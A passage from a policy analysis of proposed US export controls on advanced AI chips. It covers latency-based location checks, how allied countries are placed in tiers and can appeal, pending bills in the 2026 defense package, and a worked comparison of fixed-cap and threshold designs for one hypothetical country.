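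One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometers of distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometers away if the signal travels by fiber, or 1,500 kilometers if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore.

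A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but the chip can look closer only if a smuggler extracts its secret key and puts it in another device near the server. The method therefore works best if the key is hard to extract and there are servers near every large group of data centers.

In the Heritage Foundation commentary *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the delay method on H100s. Trade associations reply that the technology must be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this a catch-22, because companies that oppose deployment then cite the lack of deployment as a reason to wait.

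A demonstration shows that the method can work, but not how often it fails. If 1 percent of the chips in a cluster of 100,000 are offline for ordinary maintenance, the system reports 1,000 chips missing even though none were stolen. A trial in two or three allied countries would measure the failure rate without waiting for worldwide adoption.

Written promises are a weaker substitute for daily checks on the chips themselves. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) cites two CNAS researchers, Janet Egan and James Sanders, who found that the certifications for H200 sales to China face "significant verification challenges" because buyers can redirect chips once they are in the country. An ally's promises are easier to check because it can open its data centers to inspectors, but daily checks on the chips still provide more information than a form signed once.

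The Action Fund also argues that location checks would help buyers, because the United States could approve more exports without losing track of the chips. This is plausible for countries like Malaysia, where BIS cited diversion as its reason for requiring licenses. But the bill would require the check on every advanced chip before export, including those for German buyers who currently need no license. Allies would gain only if BIS relaxed its license requirements in return. A location check also cannot show who is renting the chip.

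### Promotion, demotion and appeal

A government that wants a better tier needs to know when it can apply, how long the decision will take and which requirements it failed to meet. Congress gave Australia and Britain all three for arms exports. To avoid embarrassing an ally or revealing intelligence about a particular smuggler, officials could give the ally's government the full reasons in private and publish only the part of the test it failed.

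Demoting a country is harder. Long notice protects a company halfway through building a data center, but it also gives smugglers time to stock up. Washington could let existing buyers keep buying at their usual pace during the notice period. A company that had been receiving 1,000 chips a month could then get 6,000 during six months' notice, while a new company with no past purchases would get none. If officials found evidence against one buyer, they could still stop its shipments the same day.

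An appeal means little if the officials who made the decision also hear it. A panel from other departments would be more independent but slower, and it would probably still side with the government on secret evidence. Even so, having to defend a decision to colleagues might discourage officials from making listings that nobody can explain.

### Who decides?

BIS can act quickly on its own, but it may overlook what diplomats or the military know. The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would require BIS to work with every agency on the Operating Committee for Export Policy, the interagency body that handles disputed licenses, when it approves trusted companies. The same committee would have to approve new technical limits by majority vote. This would make a hasty or purely commercial decision less likely, but it would require more meetings.

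Congress could also review decisions, as it does for major arms sales. Khawam explains that the executive branch must notify Congress 30 days before approving such a sale, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block sales, but none has succeeded. Congress's informal power is more important, because the State Department generally holds a sale back until it has satisfied any senior committee members who object during an earlier confidential review.

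For chips, this kind of congressional review would suit unusual cases, such as adding a country to the top tier. If it applied to each large order, a few members of Congress could delay a data center in Poland, possibly for reasons largely unrelated to Poland. The AI OVERWATCH Act limits congressional review to sales to countries of concern.

Allied governments have no vote on these rules. Washington could set up a council with its main suppliers, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, to write the test that places countries in tiers and to hear appeals. These governments would be more likely to enforce rules they had helped to write. The council would work better by majority vote, because if every member had a veto, one could block moving a country to a lower tier even when the others thought it urgent. Washington would probably agree to such a council only if it could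 still act alone in an emergency.

### What Congress is about to pass

On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the bill includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. As of December 9, it had not become law.

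| Bill | What it would mean for allied buyers | Status on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American customers get priority over buyers in China and other countries of concern, but allied customers do not | Passed the Senate in 2025, then dropped from that year's final defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Chips for export need location verification | In the negotiated defense bill |
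| AI OVERWATCH Act | In the 2025 House text, trusted American companies can install their own chips abroad without a license | In the negotiated defense bill, possibly without this exemption |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS gets explicit authority over renting chips as well as shipping them | Passed the House in January 2026 |

Nvidia and the White House lobbied against the GAIN AI Act. Its main principles survived in the January rule on H200 sales, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

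The trusted-company exemption in the AI OVERWATCH Act matters most for allied access. Under the 2025 House text, an American company could send chips to any country outside the list of concern without the usual license, as long as the company or a subsidiary kept ownership and control of them once they were running. The company would also have to meet the security and ownership standards, pass an annual check and keep at least half of its total computing power in the United States.

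The bill's exemption would be more generous than the current one for American companies, which covers only the five countries BIS added in November. Amazon could build in Riyadh or Doha without a license. A company with a million H100s could put 500,000 of them in India, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have allowed 70,000. The exemption would not waive the new remote-access control, because that control is in a different section of the regulations from the two the bill names.

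The exemption offers nothing to a Saudi or Indian company that wants to own its chips. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) presented this as an advantage in May, saying that ownership and leverage would "remain permanently with the United States". Commerce would have to "consider options" for extending the exemption to allies, but it could decide not to extend it.

It is also doubtful that the exemption has survived. Banks's office included the fast track for allies in its May summary of the bill but left it out in July. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, don't mention it in their account of the final text either. They quote Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, on other provisions, which he said would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB300's generation, to China for 18 months and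 require Commerce to license remote access to AI chips.

The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China, although McGuire said negotiators had softened it. If the exemption is gone, this bill could leave the Netherlands and Japan with fewer sales and no new right to chips.

### Standing access with negotiation above a threshold

Published rules could let buyers get chips up to a threshold on standard terms, while their governments negotiate larger purchases with Washington. The draft rule of March 2026 was somewhat similar, but it could have required licenses even for small orders. Saif Khan's objections to that draft, which Alper and Nellis reported, would be weaker if the rules exempted low-risk buyers below the threshold and let negotiators ask only for security measures on larger purchases.

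When a company wants to exceed the threshold, negotiation could cover its whole cluster or only the extra chips. Suppose the threshold is 25,000 GB300s and a company with 25,000 wants another 5,000. If the whole cluster is up for negotiation, Washington can threaten what the company has already built, and the company may prefer to stop growing. If only the extra 5,000 are up for negotiation, the company can reject the terms and keep its existing business.

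Buyers would also have a reason to stay just under any threshold. A buyer that needs 60,000 chips could set up three companies that each buy 20,000. Regulators would have to count together sites that share an owner or work as one system, much as BIS already does for data centers that rent to Chinese customers.

### One country under two designs

A hypothetical country of 10 million people has honest customs officers, few ties to Chinese suppliers and no sovereign wealth fund. Four buyers there want a total of 100,000 GB300s.

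Under a **fixed-cap design**, the country is outside the top group and can import a total of 3 billion TPP, or 50,000 GB300s, without a test or negotiation. Under a **test-and-threshold design**, the country has passed a published test, so each buyer can get up to 25,000 GB300s on standard terms and has to negotiate for more. Any site with more than 1,000 GB300s requires an audit. The government's project is the last to place its order.

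| Buyer and order | Fixed cap | Test and threshold |
|---|---|---|
| University, 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 with a signed certification |
| Domestic cloud company, 19,000 | 19,000 | 19,000 after an audit |
| American cloud company, 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 after an audit |
| Government project, 60,000 | 10,000 | 25,000, and up to 35,000 more by negotiation |
| Total without negotiation | 50,000 | 65,000 |

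The difference grows if the government waits three years and chips become four times as powerful. Under the fixed cap, it could still buy only 600 million TPP, which by then would be 2,500 chips. If the threshold rose in line with the best chip's performance, it would reach the equivalent of 100,000 GB300s, and the whole project could go ahead without negotiation. Washington might not welcome that, because it would have promised standing access to a cluster four times as powerful as the largest it originally thought safe. It could raise the threshold more slowly, but then more buyers would have to negotiate.

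Suppose the country has no law against reexporting chips and fails the test. Its buyers can still get 50,000 GB300s under the fixed cap. Under the other design, they need ordinary licenses and have no guaranteed amount until parliament acts. A government that expects to be slow to reform would therefore prefer the cap. BIS might prefer it too, because keeping a running total is much easier than assessing a customs service and reading the audits of every large data center.
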